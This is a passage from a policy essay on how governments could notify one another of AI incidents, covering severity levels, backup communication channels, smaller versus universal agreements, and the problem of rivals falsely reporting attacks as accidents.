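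| Shared severity levels | Proposed | A common way to describe how bad an incident is |
| Authenticated non-digital communication | Proposed | Messages that still work if networks fail or nobody trusts them |

Proposals for the missing parts often borrow from these older regimes. Zhang and colleagues report that in September 2024 a group including the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Hongjiang called on governments to create institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". A global coordinator would go further by keeping the contact list, receiving alerts and passing them on, as the IAEA does for nuclear accidents. It would not need power over developers to do that, which should make it easier to agree on.

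Shared severity levels are harder to agree on. China's guide for AI services already has four levels, while American and European laws use their own definitions. There is some common ground on the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as one expected to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They consider this definition consistent with both SB 53 and the top level of China's natural disaster plan. Lower levels would need more negotiation.

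Officials should not base the decision to send a first alert on a severity level, because early ratings are often wrong. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident at level 4 on the international seven-point scale and raised the rating to 7 a month later. Officials could send the alert first and add the rating when they know more.

Governments could keep a non-digital backup, such as a radio link or a dedicated landline, because an AI incident could affect the networks people use to report it. Since an AI system can also imitate an official's voice, they could confirm messages with code words exchanged in person beforehand. This would be slower than email and unnecessary for most incidents, but a few dozen governments could afford it.

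### Countries that host no developer

Most people live in a country with no frontier developer. If that country is in the European Union, its government can at least rely on the AI Office to receive reports. Elsewhere, a government usually has no legal right to information about an AI incident unless its own laws create one, and a developer with no staff or property there may be able to ignore those laws.

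General international law offers little help. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines in its waters. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted articles under which a country must notify others of an emergency without delay. But the articles are not a treaty, and they cover only harm through an activity's "physical consequences". That clearly includes a chlorine cloud, but it may not include a failure that begins as a faulty instruction in a data centre and ends with a hospital losing its records.

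Even a rich country with close ties to the United States can be in a weak position. Australia belonged to the network of AI institutes, yet it waited 84 days for OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal. A poorer country might not have had a national cyber centre to pass the email to.

Suppose a hospital in Zambia uses a scheduling service from a South African company, and the service runs on an American model. If the model begins to behave dangerously, the developer can warn the South African company, which can warn the hospital, which can warn its patients. Each warning depends on a contract, and nobody has to tell the Zambian health ministry. If the ministry does not hear from the hospital, it cannot check whether other hospitals have the same problem. If AI agents attack the hospital from outside, there may be no contracts connecting it to their developer.

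Even without a treaty, a government in this position can require prompt notice in its own contracts for AI services, and make hospitals and banks do the same. It can also name one contact point, publish the number and make sure someone answers it at night. A group of countries could set a common rule for access to their markets, since a developer might stop selling to one small country but would be less willing to leave twenty. The Future Society recommends that middle powers and governments in the Global South coordinate their positions before major international meetings, and that international bodies pay for help in building national systems. A ministry with one cyber specialist would need that help to act on an alert that arrives in English in the middle of the night.

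### Universal notice or a smaller agreement

A notification agreement could start with a few governments, because a handful of countries host almost all the frontier developers and most of the computing capacity their models need. These governments can question the developer, order a shutdown or ask a data centre to search for copies of the model. A small group can also share sensitive details that its members would not send to every government. Chan considers a "grand bargain" or arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but a notification agreement among a few governments would require much less. A scholar quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China prefers narrow agreements where interests overlap, and suggests joint or parallel exercises and a way to communicate about incidents.

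But a small group leaves out most of the people who could be harmed. Its members would also choose when to tell everyone else, and might put their companies' reputations first. During COVID-19, a government could at least get warnings from WHO without being on good terms with China.

A universal system is cheaper to run than it may seem, provided it has a central coordinator. If n countries each made a separate agreement with every other, they would need

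n × (n − 1) / 2

agreements. For ten countries this is 45. For the 193 members of the United Nations it is 18,528, which nobody could negotiate or keep up to date. With a coordinator in the middle, 193 contact points are enough.

The two systems can also carry different information. Governments that host developers or large data centres could share technical details, such as which model was involved and how they were trying to stop it. Everyone else would receive a short alert listing the kinds of service at risk and the steps their operators should take. Health ministries, for example, might learn that a scheduling model was failing and that hospitals should switch to paper. The alert could leave out how the failure happened.

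The health regulations' method of deciding what to report would work for this short alert. A government might have to send one if an incident met two of four tests: it could seriously harm people, the developer could not stop it, it had reached systems in another country, and the same model served essential services abroad. The Medicare incident would have met the third test but probably not the others, so it would have called for a direct message to Australia but not a worldwide alert. Direct messages and worldwide alerts should both be compulsory, because Australia needed to know about an incident that did not warrant a worldwide alert.

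A universal agreement without the United States or China would still be worth having, but it would be much weaker. The coordinator could collect reports from victims and researchers, as WHO does, and ask the developer's government to confirm them, but it could not make that government answer. For now, the most realistic order is probably to set up a working channel between the two largest AI powers first, then an agreement to forward alerts from it, and then a coordinator that any country can join.

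### Secrecy and rivalry

Governments have reasons to keep AI incidents secret. A report could reveal an unfixed weakness, the abilities of an unreleased model, or how an intelligence agency learned of the incident. Triolo expects the US–China channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A first message can leave out much of this information. For example, one country can warn another that an agent has reached the other's water companies without explaining how the agent got in. But if only a secret model could have done the damage, the warning itself would reveal something about that model. A government may then stay silent, and the wording of the agreement probably can't prevent that. The nuclear convention has a similar limit, since it makes notice of weapons accidents voluntary.

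A more basic objection is that rivalry between the United States and China may prevent a notification agreement. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. But notification does not limit what a country may build. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the nuclear convention during the Cold War, and Trump himself agreed to the incident channel.

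A rival could also lie, for example by attacking a power grid and then reporting an accident. Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that a fifth of serious AI intrusions from a rival country are deliberate. Its government calls to report an accident in 80 percent of the genuine accidents, and falsely does so in 20 percent of the deliberate attacks. The chance that an intrusion was deliberate, given a call, is:

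(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.06

The call lowers the chance that the event was an attack from 20 percent to about 6 percent. If no call comes, the chance rises to 50 percent by the same reasoning, so staying silent about a real accident is dangerous for the country that caused it. But if the rival is just as likely to call after an attack as after an accident, the call provides no information and the chance stays at 20 percent.

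The call therefore has to include something the other side can check and an attacker would not want to give. The caller could stop the agents at an agreed time, identify the accounts they had used, or hand over the keys they had stolen. The receiving government could confirm each of these within hours, without trusting the caller or learning how the model works.
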